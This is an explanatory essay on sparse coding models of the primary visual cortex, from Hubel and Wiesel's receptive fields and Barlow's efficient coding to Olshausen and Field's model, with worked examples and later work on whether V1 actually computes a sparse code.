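# Sparse coding in the visual cortex and what it shows about inferring mechanism from representation

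## The visual cortex, receptive fields and the idea of an efficient code

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to an edge or a bar of light at a particular place, angle and width. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a computer model to describe photographs of natural scenes with few active elements. The training used no brain data, yet the model's filters closely resembled the patterns of light and dark that drive V1 neurons. Neuroscientists have since argued about what this resemblance shows. V1 may compute what the model computes, or natural scenes may have a structure that many quite different systems would pick up, in which case the resemblance mostly reflects the structure of the photographs. A similar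 question arises in AI research, where researchers fit models of the same family to the internal activity of large neural networks, hoping to learn how those networks work.

### What a V1 neuron responds to

Much of the vocabulary comes from experiments on cats in the 1950s. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised 24 cats, placed a fine tungsten electrode in the striate cortex (another name for V1) and shone small spots of light into the animals' eyes. The spots were usually about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. They recorded from several hundred neurons and studied 45 of them closely, for two to nine hours each. At some positions the spot made a neuron fire faster, and at others it suppressed the firing until the light went off, when the neuron gave a burst. Hubel and Wiesel marked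 the effect at each position to map the neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that drives it.

Retinal neurons have receptive fields too, usually a round centre surrounded by a ring with the opposite effect. In the cortex, by contrast, one neuron had a vertical strip, one degree wide and four degrees long, where light suppressed firing, and regions on either side where light increased it. A spot of light covering the whole field did not change its firing, because the two effects cancelled. Another neuron fired strongly to a vertical slit of light and not at all to the same slit turned horizontally. Neurons with such separate regions are called simple cells. Complex cells, which Hubel and Wiesel distinguished from them in 1962, lack these regions, so the exact position of the light and dark parts of a stimulus within the field has little effect on their response.

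A weighted sum explains the slit result. In a three-by-three patch of pixels, each row has the weights −1, 2 and −1, and the total is the sum of each pixel's brightness times its weight. A vertical slit of brightness 1 down the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal slit across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and uniform light over the patch also gives 0.

A grid of weights used this way is called a linear filter. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) explain in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that most models of neurons in the early visual system start with one. A second stage turns the weighted sum into a firing rate, for instance by replacing negative sums with zero, because a firing rate can't be negative. To recover a real neuron's weights, experimenters often show it random visual noise and average the images that came just before each spike (an electrical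 pulse). Pixels that don't influence the neuron average out to grey, leaving the filter.

For simple cells the result tends to look like a small patch of stripes that fades at the edges. The usual formula for such a patch is the Gabor function, which Dennis Gabor introduced in 1946 for communications engineering. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, writes a vertical one in essentially this form:

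g(x, y) = exp(−[x²/(2W²) + y²/(2L²)]) × cos(2πfx + φ)

The cosine produces vertical stripes, with f cycles of light and dark per unit of distance, and φ shifts them sideways. The exponential is a bell-shaped bump of width W and length L that fades the stripes out. Papers on V1 describe such a filter as localised (it covers a small part of the image), oriented (its stripes run one way) and bandpass (it responds to stripes of about one width and hardly at all to much finer or coarser ones). Relying on the physiologist David Tolhurst, Chirimuuta and Gold write in *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?* that the Gabor model accounts for only roughly half of what simple cells do in anaesthetised animals.

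Even a perfect fit would only summarize how a cell's output relates to its input. Hubel and Wiesel labelled some regions "inhibitory" but warned that the word was only descriptive. Firing might drop because other neurons actively inhibit the cell or because a steady source of excitation has weakened, and either kind of wiring could produce the same map.

### Why a brain might code images this way

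In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what all this processing is for. He remarked that a wing would baffle anyone who did not know that birds fly, however well they had described its feathers and muscles. The answer he developed at most length, the efficient coding hypothesis, was that relays along the sensory pathways recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is 1 − H/(CT), where H is the average information in a message, T is the message's average duration and C is the most information the channel can carry per second. It is the share of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. A morning newspaper does not report that the sun set last night, because readers will assume it did unless told otherwise. Nerves could save impulses in the same way, by not signalling what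 is expected.

Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y, each of which either fires or stays silent in a short interval. That makes four possible inputs, four possible outputs and 24 ways to give each input its own output. Suppose, with invented figures, that neither input fires 80% of the time, both fire 10% of the time, A fires alone 9% and B fires alone 1%. Passing the signals straight through takes an average of 0.30 impulses per interval. A more economical code uses silence for the most common input, X alone for "both", Y alone for "A alone", and X and Y together for "B alone", the rarest. The average falls to 0.21, and no information is lost because each input still has its own output. Y now fires exactly when A and B differ. Swapping the roles of X and Y would take just as few impulses, so minimising impulses narrows the 24 codes to two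 but gives no reason to prefer either.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that he had been right to stress redundancy but wrong to stress compression. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons. The cortex therefore seems to have far more capacity than the nerves that feed it, so redundancy should increase there. On the revised view, a good code makes hidden regularities in the input explicit, and saving space is secondary.

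Any argument that a code is efficient depends on what the input is like, and for a long time few vision scientists had studied that. Field's 1987 paper used six photographs from England and Greece, with no buildings or roads. He passed them through sets of Gabor filters that differed in bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which each filter responds. Bandwidth is measured in octaves, and one octave is a doubling of frequency. The number of filters stayed about equal to the number of pixels, so no code had the advantage of more filters.

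In these photographs, the amplitude of the light–dark variation falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), so every octave has about the same energy. Filters tuned to different stripe widths therefore had about the same variance in their responses. That variance could still be spread over many moderate responses or concentrated in a few large ones. Field measured how much of the total variance came from the most active 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the filters.

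Two artificial images showed that the best filter bandwidth depends on the image. The broadest filters packed the most variance into the fewest active units for scattered dots, while the narrowest did so for a mixture of ten sine waves. Bandwidths between half an octave and one and a half octaves worked best for the photographs, with one possible exception. Most filters of this kind return values near zero on a natural photograph, and a few return large ones. Field judged the tuning of simple cells well suited to the photographs, though he said that six images were not a proof.

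Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, repeated the exercise with 55 scenes and a single statistic, kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A filter that gives +1 on half of all image patches and −1 on the other half has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 1. A filter that gives zero on 98 patches in every 100 and about +7.1 and −7.1 on the remaining two has the same variance but a kurtosis of 50. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, though many papers subtract 3 to make this zero. In Field's scenes, kurtosis peaked when the filters had the bandwidths of cells in the visual cortex.

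He contrasted compact codes, which describe an image with as few units as possible, with the code he proposed for vision, which keeps all the units. Each unit is about as likely as any other to respond at some point, but only a few respond to any one image.

### Two ways of being sparse

A sparse code, then, is a description of each input that uses few active elements out of many available. "Few" hides an ambiguity. Lifetime sparseness is how rarely one neuron responds across many stimuli. Population sparseness is how few neurons respond to one stimulus. For firing rates, *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses an index from the physiologists Vinje and Gallant that serves for both:

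S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, the rᵢ are one neuron's average firing rates in response to n stimuli. For population sparseness, they are the firing rates of n neurons during one stimulus. The index is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. The rates in this table are invented and are given in spikes per second.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Lifetime sparseness |
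|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Population sparseness** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Neuron B is as sparse over its lifetime as the index allows, since only photo 1 drives it. But photo 1 drives every neuron in the table, so the population's response to it is not sparse at all. Neuron A fires to every photo, including the three with the sparsest population response. Recording only from B would not show how many other neurons were firing at the same moment. The kurtosis of a single filter's responses has the same limitation.

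### Goal, procedure and parts

Marr's *Vision* (1982) makes a point similar to Barlow's about wings, that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. Marr, who worked on both brain theory and computer vision, had come to think that recording from neurons describes their behaviour without explaining it. His opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, uses the example of neurons that respond to the sight of a hand. Physiologists had found some, but the discovery did not help anyone program a hand detector.

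Marr's remedy was to separate three questions about a system: what its goal is, what procedure it follows, and what physically carries out that procedure. He called these the computational level, the level of representation and algorithm, and the level of implementation. A shop till's goal is to add up prices, and addition is the right operation because a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the counter. The till might add the rightmost digits first and carry, or it might convert everything to binary. Transistors might carry out the procedure, or cogs in an older machine.

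Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that the first level must cover both what a system computes and why, and that the reason usually lies outside the system. Their example is Marr's theory of edge detection, in which early vision detects sharp changes in brightness because in the physical world such changes often fall at the boundaries of objects.

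A representation is the form in which a system encodes information. In a till, Arabic, Roman or binary numerals stand for prices, and in V1, firing rates stand for an image. A mechanism is the parts of a system, what each does, and how their interactions produce the behaviour to be explained. Two tills can print identical receipts but differ in both representation and mechanism, so a customer who kept every receipt for ten years still could not tell a decimal till from a binary one. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several accounts equally well. Opening the case would show which till was which, and cutting one wire to see which totals went wrong might also do so.

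Olshausen and Field found that elements of their model respond to patterns similar to those that neurons in V1 respond to. This resemblance is mainly evidence about representation, and inferring V1's goal or procedure from it requires a further argument. Barlow called his own proposals "orientating ideas" and denied that they were detailed hypotheses about mechanism.

V1 researchers had already met this problem with the simple cell. Hubel and Wiesel suggested in 1962 that a simple cell gets its elongated field by adding up signals from a row of neurons with round fields, one stage earlier in the pathway. That wiring would produce roughly the right receptive field map, but other circuits could too, including ones in which cortical neurons excite and inhibit one another. As Chirimuuta and Gold recount, recordings from inside the cells, which Hirsch and colleagues published in 1998, showed what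 the maps could not, that cortical neurons receive a good deal of both excitation and inhibition from within the cortex.

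## How the sparse coding model works

In his earlier studies, Field had taken Gabor filters as given and looked for the bandwidths that made their responses sparsest. Olshausen and Field instead started from random patterns and let a learning procedure change every pixel. The procedure aimed to describe photographs accurately and with few active elements. Several groups had already trained learning algorithms on natural images, hoping to get filters like those of simple cells, but none had produced a full set that was localised, oriented and bandpass and could also describe any image patch.

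### Images as sums of patterns

The model treats a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the patch at pixel (x, y). Each φᵢ is a basis function, a pattern the same size as the patch, and its activity aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The full set of basis functions is called the dictionary. After learning, the basis functions stay fixed and only the activities change from one image to the next.

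The sparse coding model builds an image from activities, while a linear filter works in the opposite direction and computes a number from an image. Building an image from known activities only requires addition. Finding the activities that suit a given image is harder, and researchers call that step inference.

A camera with only two pixels is a simple example, because each of its pictures is a pair of numbers. Suppose that every picture it takes is a positive or negative multiple of either (1, 0) or (0.8, 0.6). Both patterns have length 1. Their overlap, found by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the results, is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The sparsest dictionary for this camera consists of these two patterns, since every picture then needs only one active element.

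### Why principal components fall short

The standard tool for finding patterns in data was principal components analysis. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the camera's two patterns are equally common and equally strong, the first principal component points midway between them and accounts for 90% of the variance. Neither component is a pattern that the camera ever produces, and describing any picture requires both.

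Principal component analysis also gives poor results on photographs. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8×8-pixel patches from natural scenes. The components spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority looked like no known cortical receptive field. The first few looked oriented only because each was a mixture of a few very coarse waves.

Principal component analysis is limited because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. As Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) explain in their review of image statistics, researchers commonly assume that such a correlation depends on the distance and direction between the two pixels, but not on their location in the image. Under that assumption, sine waves running across the entire image are a valid set of principal components, and nothing in the correlations would favour a small patch of stripes in one corner.

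Pairwise correlations also determine only the strength of each wave, not its phase, which is how far it is shifted sideways. A sharp edge between dark and light appears where waves of many widths line up, and shifting those waves at random turns the edge into cloudy noise. Olshausen and Field found that noise of this kind, with the same wave strengths as natural images, gave principal components that looked identical to those from photographs, so the method could not have been picking up edges.

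Olshausen and Field tested the same point on a picture of squiggly lines in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). They built new images to match the picture's statistics. When they matched the statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, the new image contained no lines. When they matched the joint statistics of nine pixels at a time, in 3×3 blocks, it contained short oriented strokes. A line takes at least three pixels to define, so a method that considers only two at a time will miss it. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that other researchers had derived oriented filters from pairwise correlations, but only by adding further constraints, such as requiring each filter to cover a small area.

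### The cost of a description

Olshausen and Field replaced the search for directions of high variance with a single cost, which the learning procedure tries to make as small as possible:

E = Σ over pixels [I − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all the pixels. The second term penalizes activity. The constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting to make the code sparser, and σ is a scaling constant.

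The function S has to penalize a few large activities less than many moderate ones. One choice was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ set to 1, two elements with activities of 1 and 0 give a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. If both have activity 0.71, the sum of their squares is the same but the penalty rises to about 0.81. The absolute value |x| widens the gap, with penalties of 1 and 1.41. Olshausen and Field tried both of these functions and a third, −exp(−x²), and got qualitatively similar dictionaries from all three.

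Olshausen and Field wanted sparseness for a reason that goes back to Barlow. They wanted the activities to be as statistically independent as possible, so that no element repeated information carried by another. The entropies of the separate activities (roughly, how unpredictable each one is) always add up to at least the entropy of the whole set, and equal it only when the activities are independent. If the code keeps its information about the image, lowering the separate entropies should therefore reduce redundancy. A sparse activity has low entropy because it is nearly always close to zero. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images suit a sparse code because a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one image.

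They also interpreted the same cost in terms of probability, an idea they credited to George Harpur. Suppose that each image is a sum of patterns plus random noise, and that each pattern is usually absent or faint. The activities with the lowest cost are then the most probable ones given the image. Each penalty function corresponds to a different assumption about how often strong activities occur. Under this interpretation, λ and S represent a guess about how images arise rather than properties of neurons.

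### Finding the activities and learning the dictionary

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and finds the activities for one image patch. Each activity changes, up to constant factors, at the rate

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until all of them settle. The first term, bᵢ, is the match between the patch and basis function i, which is just what a linear filter with that shape would compute. In the second term, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between functions i and j, so every active element pushes down the elements that resemble it. The third term, where S′ is the slope of the penalty, pulls each activity towards zero.

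The outer loop changes the dictionary. Once the activities have settled for a batch of patches, each basis function moves by

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

where Î is the reconstruction, η is a small step size and the angle brackets mean an average over the batch. I − Î is whatever the current description has missed. A patch in which element i is silent has no effect on φᵢ. Where the element is active, its pattern shifts a little towards the missing part. If a vertical stripe keeps becoming active for edges that lean slightly to the right, the errors will tend to lie along the leaning edge, and over many updates the stripe will tilt to match.

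Doubling every basis function and halving every activity leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the sparseness penalty, so without some constraint the functions would keep growing. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually adjusting the length of each function so that all the activities kept the same variance.

They pointed out that a network with local connections could carry out both loops. Each unit would receive input from the image, and inhibition from itself and from units with overlapping patterns. The connections would change by a Hebbian rule, which depends on the activity at both ends of a connection, applied to the leftover error. For the experiment, though, they found the activities with the conjugate gradient method, a general-purpose routine for minimising functions, and stopped it once the value being minimised was changing by less than 1%. That routine is not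 a plausible model of a neural circuit. The equations allow for a circuit that could do the same job, but the published dictionary is not evidence that V1 contains one.

### Tests with planted patterns

Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested whether the procedure could find known sparse structure in three sets of artificial images. In the first, each pixel varied independently and was usually close to zero. The second used gratings, stripes that cover the whole patch, in place of single pixels. The third used Gabor patches that overlapped one another, like the two patterns of the two-pixel camera. For each set, the procedure started from random basis functions and recovered the patterns used to make the images.

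This rules out the possibility that the procedure produces Gabor-like shapes whatever its input. The artificial images suited the model, however, because each was a sum of sparse patterns, exactly as the model assumes. Photographs do not quite fit this assumption. Simoncelli and Olshausen point out that a nearer object hides what lies behind it, so the light from the two does not add. The model is therefore an approximation for photographs, and no one has a list of their true patterns against which to check the answer.

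### What the model learned from ten photographs

The photographs showed natural surroundings in the American northwest. There were ten, each 512 by 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first passed them through a filter that multiplied each spatial frequency f by

R(f) = f × exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f cancels the roughly 1/f fall in amplitude that Field had measured, a step called whitening. Without it, the coarsest variations would dominate the squared error, and describing finer detail would do little to reduce it. The exponential removes the highest frequencies, where the square grid of pixels introduces artefacts. This preprocessing has a rough counterpart in biology. Simoncelli and Olshausen recount that Atick and Redlich, in the early 1990s, found that single-cell recordings were consistent with whitening combined with a filter that removes noise.

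Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the filtered photographs. The functions started with random values and were updated after every 100 patches. They stopped changing appreciably after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

By then the vast majority of the functions had become small patches of stripes, each with its own position, angle and width. A few low-frequency ones still covered a larger area. Together the functions spanned the full range of positions, angles and widths, so they could describe any image patch. With a mean squared error equal to 10% of the variance of the images, the activities had an entropy of 4.0 bits and a kurtosis of 20, compared with 4.6 bits and 7.0 for the initial random functions.

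The figure of 7.0 is already well above that of a bell curve. Olshausen and Field applied the same penalty to the random functions, and the inner loop alone made their activities fairly sparse. Training then found patterns that allowed even sparser activities. Sparse activity in such a model therefore comes partly from the dictionary and partly from the inference, and measuring sparseness alone does not separate the two.

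Olshausen and Field used no brain recordings in the cost function or the learning rule. They compared the basis functions with physiologists' published measurements only after the functions had been learned. Physiologists measure receptive fields, whereas a basis function is a pattern for building images, so Olshausen and Field first had to measure something equivalent to a receptive field for each unit. They presented single-pixel spots at every position and recorded each unit's activity, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with their cats. The resulting maps closely resembled the basis functions but were somewhat more confined in space. Olshausen and Field attributed this difference to the penalty, which makes each unit more selective.

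| | Model, average (standard deviation) | Simple cells, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth in octaves | 1.1 (0.5) | 1.5 |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 (0.5) | 2 |

Olshausen and Field called these figures "reasonably similar", which seems fair. The model's functions are on average stubbier than the receptive fields of simple cells and tuned to a narrower range of stripe widths, but they vary a good deal, and the typical cell falls within or not far outside their spread. The agreement is more in general form than in exact proportions, and it concerns only the spatial layout of the receptive field. Olshausen and Field said their model left several things unexplained, including direction selectivity (a stronger response to movement in one direction than the other) and the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

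They drew two conclusions from the result, and the later dispute arose from the tension between them. The first was that two aims, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. The second was that the result should not be surprising, since it "simply reflects" the localised, oriented structures in natural images.

### More elements than dimensions

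The 1996 dictionary had 192 functions for describing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixel values, but in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland reported that a patch of that size keeps only about 100 independent dimensions after whitening and the removal of the highest frequencies. By that count, the dictionary had nearly twice as many functions as it strictly needed, which makes it overcomplete.

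With an overcomplete dictionary, many different sets of activities can reproduce the same picture, so inference has to choose among them. Suppose the dictionary for the two-pixel camera contains (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The picture (0.8, 0.6) is the second element with activity 1, but it is also 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the third. These two representations and infinitely many other mixtures all give zero squared error. The absolute-value penalty is 1 for the single element and 1.4 for the pair, so it favors the single element.

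Olshausen and Field (1997) explained in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that neurons' responses are therefore no longer simple weighted sums. Because the basis functions overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a particular image, so an element may match part of the image well and still remain silent. Physiologists had observed that simple cells depart slightly from linear behaviour, and Olshausen and Field offered this selection among overlapping elements as a possible explanation. Their suggestion goes beyond the resemblance in shape, since it concerns how units should affect one another when an animal looks at a natural scene.

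The overcomplete case is more relevant to V1 because, as Barlow pointed out, the cortex has vastly more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres. If the dictionary has only as many elements as the input has dimensions, and the model reconstructs the input exactly, sparse coding is formally equivalent to independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent parts of a signal.

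The degree of overcompleteness affects what the model learns. Olshausen and colleagues trained dictionaries with 2.5, 5 and 10 times as many elements as dimensions, and for each size they set the average share of active elements at 10%, 5% or 1%. With 100 elements and no overcompleteness, they got Gabor-like patches. As they added elements or demanded sparser activity, the shapes no longer formed a single cluster. The largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 functions, contained long thin ridges, round blobs with no orientation, and gratings. They trained all of these dictionaries on the same collection of photographs with the same kind of objective function. So the Gabor-like shape depends on settings the researcher chooses as well as on the photographs.

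### Competition between overlapping elements

In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues described a network that finds sparse activities by a simpler route than the original equations, the locally competitive algorithm. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give a version in which activities cannot be negative, like firing rates. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ, comparable to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which changes according to

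τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σ Gₖₙ aₙ − uₖ

The time constant τ sets how fast the state uₖ changes. As before, bₖ is the match between the input and the unit's own pattern, and Gₖₙ is the overlap between patterns k and n. The sum runs over all the other units. A unit's output aₖ is zero when its state is at or below a threshold λ, and uₖ − λ when its state is above it. A unit therefore inhibits the others only when it is active, and in proportion to how closely their patterns resemble its own.

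The two-pixel camera illustrates the inhibition. The dictionary contains φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. The input is φ₁, and the threshold is 0.1. The first unit's match with the input is 1 and the second's is 0.8.

Without inhibition, each unit's activity is its own match minus the threshold, which gives 0.9 and 0.7. But the second unit responds only because its pattern resembles the first unit's, so the code represents the same input twice. The sum 0.9φ₁ + 0.7φ₂ is (1.46, 0.42), a poor copy of (1, 0).

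With inhibition, both states start at zero and begin to rise. The second unit's state climbs to about 0.38 after one and a half time constants. By then the first unit is inhibiting it strongly enough to turn it round, and after about eleven time constants it drops below the threshold. The first unit, now free of inhibition, settles at 0.9. The drive left to the second is

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08

which is below 0.1, so it stays silent. The last row of the table uses the cost from Paiton and colleagues, which is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activities.

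| | Independent thresholds | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Activity of unit 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reconstruction of (1, 0) | (1.46, 0.42) | (0.9, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.388 | 0.010 |
| Cost | 0.354 | 0.095 |

Researchers call this effect explaining away. Once the first element has accounted for the input, little is left for the second to account for, although its pattern still matches the input well. In the large dictionaries that Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland trained, a long edge activates a ridge-like element and leaves an overlapping blob silent, even when the blob substantially matches the image.

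Both columns of the table use the same dictionary, but in the left-hand column each unit's output depends only on its own match with the input, while in the right-hand column it also depends on the activity of all the other units. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that AI researchers use to build sparse dictionaries for larger models, usually compute their activities in a single pass, without this competition between units.

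Other methods can also produce the values in the right-hand column. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, proved that the competitive network converges to the activities that minimise the cost function whenever there is a single best answer. Any other method that minimises the same cost function must then reach the same activities. One such method is FISTA, a fast optimisation algorithm that *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019) uses in a model of early vision. That paper describes sparse coding as explaining away, but acknowledges that FISTA provides no way to learn an explicit set of connections between neighbouring units. The locally competitive algorithm specifies such connections, so it appeals to people who want to build circuits. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via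 the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) uses it to test neuromorphic hardware, chips whose design borrows from networks of neurons.

In Marr's terms, the cost function belongs to the computational level, while conjugate gradients, FISTA and the competitive network are different procedures for minimizing it. The 1996 comparison with simple cells could not distinguish among these procedures, and it provided little evidence even about whether the units compete. Olshausen and Field's units did compete, yet their spot-by-spot maps looked much like the basis functions. Units that only filtered the image and applied a threshold would have given maps of the same general form. The difference is much more obvious when a stimulus resembles one unit's pattern but fits a neighbour's better. For example, the second unit responds to φ₁ with 0.7 when the units don't compete and with 0 when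 they do.

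## The case that V1 computes a sparse code

Olshausen and Field asked in the subtitle of their 1997 paper whether V1 uses a sparse, overcomplete code. Other researchers, including Michael DeWeese and Christopher Rozell, have since built a case that it does, based on more than the resemblance between filters and receptive fields. Their strongest argument is that one principle accounts for several facts about V1 that otherwise seem unrelated. As in 1996, nobody fits the model's individual units to recordings of neurons.

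Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Neurons in V1 have certain receptive fields and respond to stimuli in certain ways.
2. A system that learns a sparse code for natural images develops the same fields and responses.
3. Systems built on other principles reproduce them less well.
4. So V1 probably computes a sparse code.

The argument that V1 computes a sparse code is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion is only probable. A match between the sparse coding model and V1 supports the conclusion more strongly if the match would be unlikely without a sparse code. Suppose, for illustration, that a match would occur 90% of the time if V1 used a sparse code and 30% of the time if it didn't. Finding a match would then triple the odds that V1 uses a sparse code. If a match would occur 80% of the time even without a sparse code, finding one would raise the odds by only an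 eighth.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about rivals, which the basic shape of the filters does little to support. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) reports that a broad class of learning rules produces oriented fields from natural images. More detailed or unusual facts about V1 could support the premise better, provided that the rivals' predictions about them are wrong.

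### The variety of receptive fields

The first detailed comparison went against the model. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (2002), Ringach recorded from simple cells in anaesthetised macaques while showing them a rapid sequence of gratings with random widths, angles and phases. He worked out each receptive field from the gratings that tended to precede a spike. Because even a tiny eye movement would blur the result, he discarded 37 of 107 measurements, leaving 70 cells.

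Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each field, then multiplied the width and length of its bell-shaped bump separately by the frequency of its stripes. The two products describe a field's shape regardless of its size, position or angle. When width times frequency is 0.1, the bump fades well before the next stripe begins, and the field looks like a blob. At 0.5, the neighbouring stripes still have about 60% of their full strength.

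The macaque fields ranged from blobs to patches with several long stripes. Ringach applied the same procedure to the filters from sparse coding and independent component analysis. Both sets had too many stripes, and neither included the blob-like fields common in macaque V1, which have little preference for any angle. So for many cells, the second premise was false of the models that existed at the time.

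Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the failure to the penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty discourages large total activity but lets many units stay weakly active. Rehn and Sommer instead penalized every active unit by a fixed amount θ, however strong its activity. If each pattern has length 1, adding a unit with activity a can reduce the error term (half the squared error) by at most a²/2. Using the unit is worthwhile only if a²/2 is greater than θ, so its activity must exceed √(2θ). With θ = 0.31, the value they used, the minimum is about 0.79, so units should be either silent or clearly active. The trained network's activities showed a gap of about this size.

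Rehn and Sommer trained both kinds of model on natural images, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and compared the results with data Ringach had supplied on 146 macaque cells. The model with the original penalty produced edge detectors but no blobs and no receptive fields with many stripes. The model with the new penalty produced all three, and their lengths and widths varied over a range close to that of the macaque cells. Rehn and Sommer think this happens because each unit in the new network helps describe only a small, tightly selected set of images.

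This restores the second premise, but the fit is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would have been, because Rehn and Sommer used the same kind of data to motivate, tune and test the new model. They changed the penalty because of the mismatch with Ringach's data. They also tried values of the free parameter θ across several orders of magnitude and kept, for each model, the value that produced fields most like the monkeys'.

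The fit still counts as some evidence. The original model also had a parameter tuned to the same data and still failed, and adjusting one number gives little control over the shapes of hundreds of filters. Rehn and Sommer's spot checks suggested that fine adjustments to θ made little difference. They also had reasons for counting active units that were unrelated to receptive fields. In their simulations, identifying an image from the new code took almost ten times fewer spikes than from the old one, which would save a brain energy.

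A larger difficulty is that other repairs also work. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland obtained blob-shaped receptive fields by enlarging the dictionary and demanding sparser activity, without a fixed penalty for each unit used. "Sparse coding" therefore covers a family of models. If some member of the family could fit almost any plausible mixture of receptive-field shapes, then finding one that fits the macaque's mixture barely raises the odds that V1 computes a sparse code.

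One way round this is to test the learned shapes on new data. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues used filters from a sparse coding model of natural scenes as the fixed first stage of networks that predict the responses of individual neurons. Their data came from 1,413 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed thousands of black-and-white bars, curves, corners and crosses. The sparse coding filters gave better predictions than Gabor filters, especially for neurons that preferred complex patterns. This is good evidence that the shapes are useful for describing V1, but not that V1 infers sparse activities, because the filters worked without competition and Wu and colleagues fitted the later stages to each neuron's responses.

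### Learning with spikes and local signals

V1 could hardly use a sparse code if neurons were unable to learn one. Neurons communicate by spikes, while the units in the 1996 model exchange continuous numbers. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, can presumably change only in response to signals that reach it. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, pointed out that the usual learning rule breaks this restriction. Let Xₖ be the brightness of pixel k, nᵢ the activity of unit i, and Qᵢₖ the strength of the connection between them. Olshausen and Field's rule then changes the connection in proportion to

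nᵢ (Xₖ − Σⱼ nⱼ Qⱼₖ)

The sum runs over every unit in the network, so the synapse would need to know the activity and the connections of neurons it has no contact with. In Zylberberg and colleagues' network, SAILnet, the change is proportional to

nᵢ (Xₖ − nᵢ Qᵢₖ)

which involves only the two ends of the connection and its present strength. If unit i is the only active unit, the two expressions are identical. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the local rule approximates the other one, averaged over several images, when activity is very sparse and the units fire independently. Two further local rules maintain those conditions. One adjusts the inhibition between units to keep their firing uncorrelated, and the other raises a unit's threshold when it fires more often than a target rate. In this account sparseness has a use that the original argument did not mention, since it lets neurons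 learn a shared description of an image from local signals.

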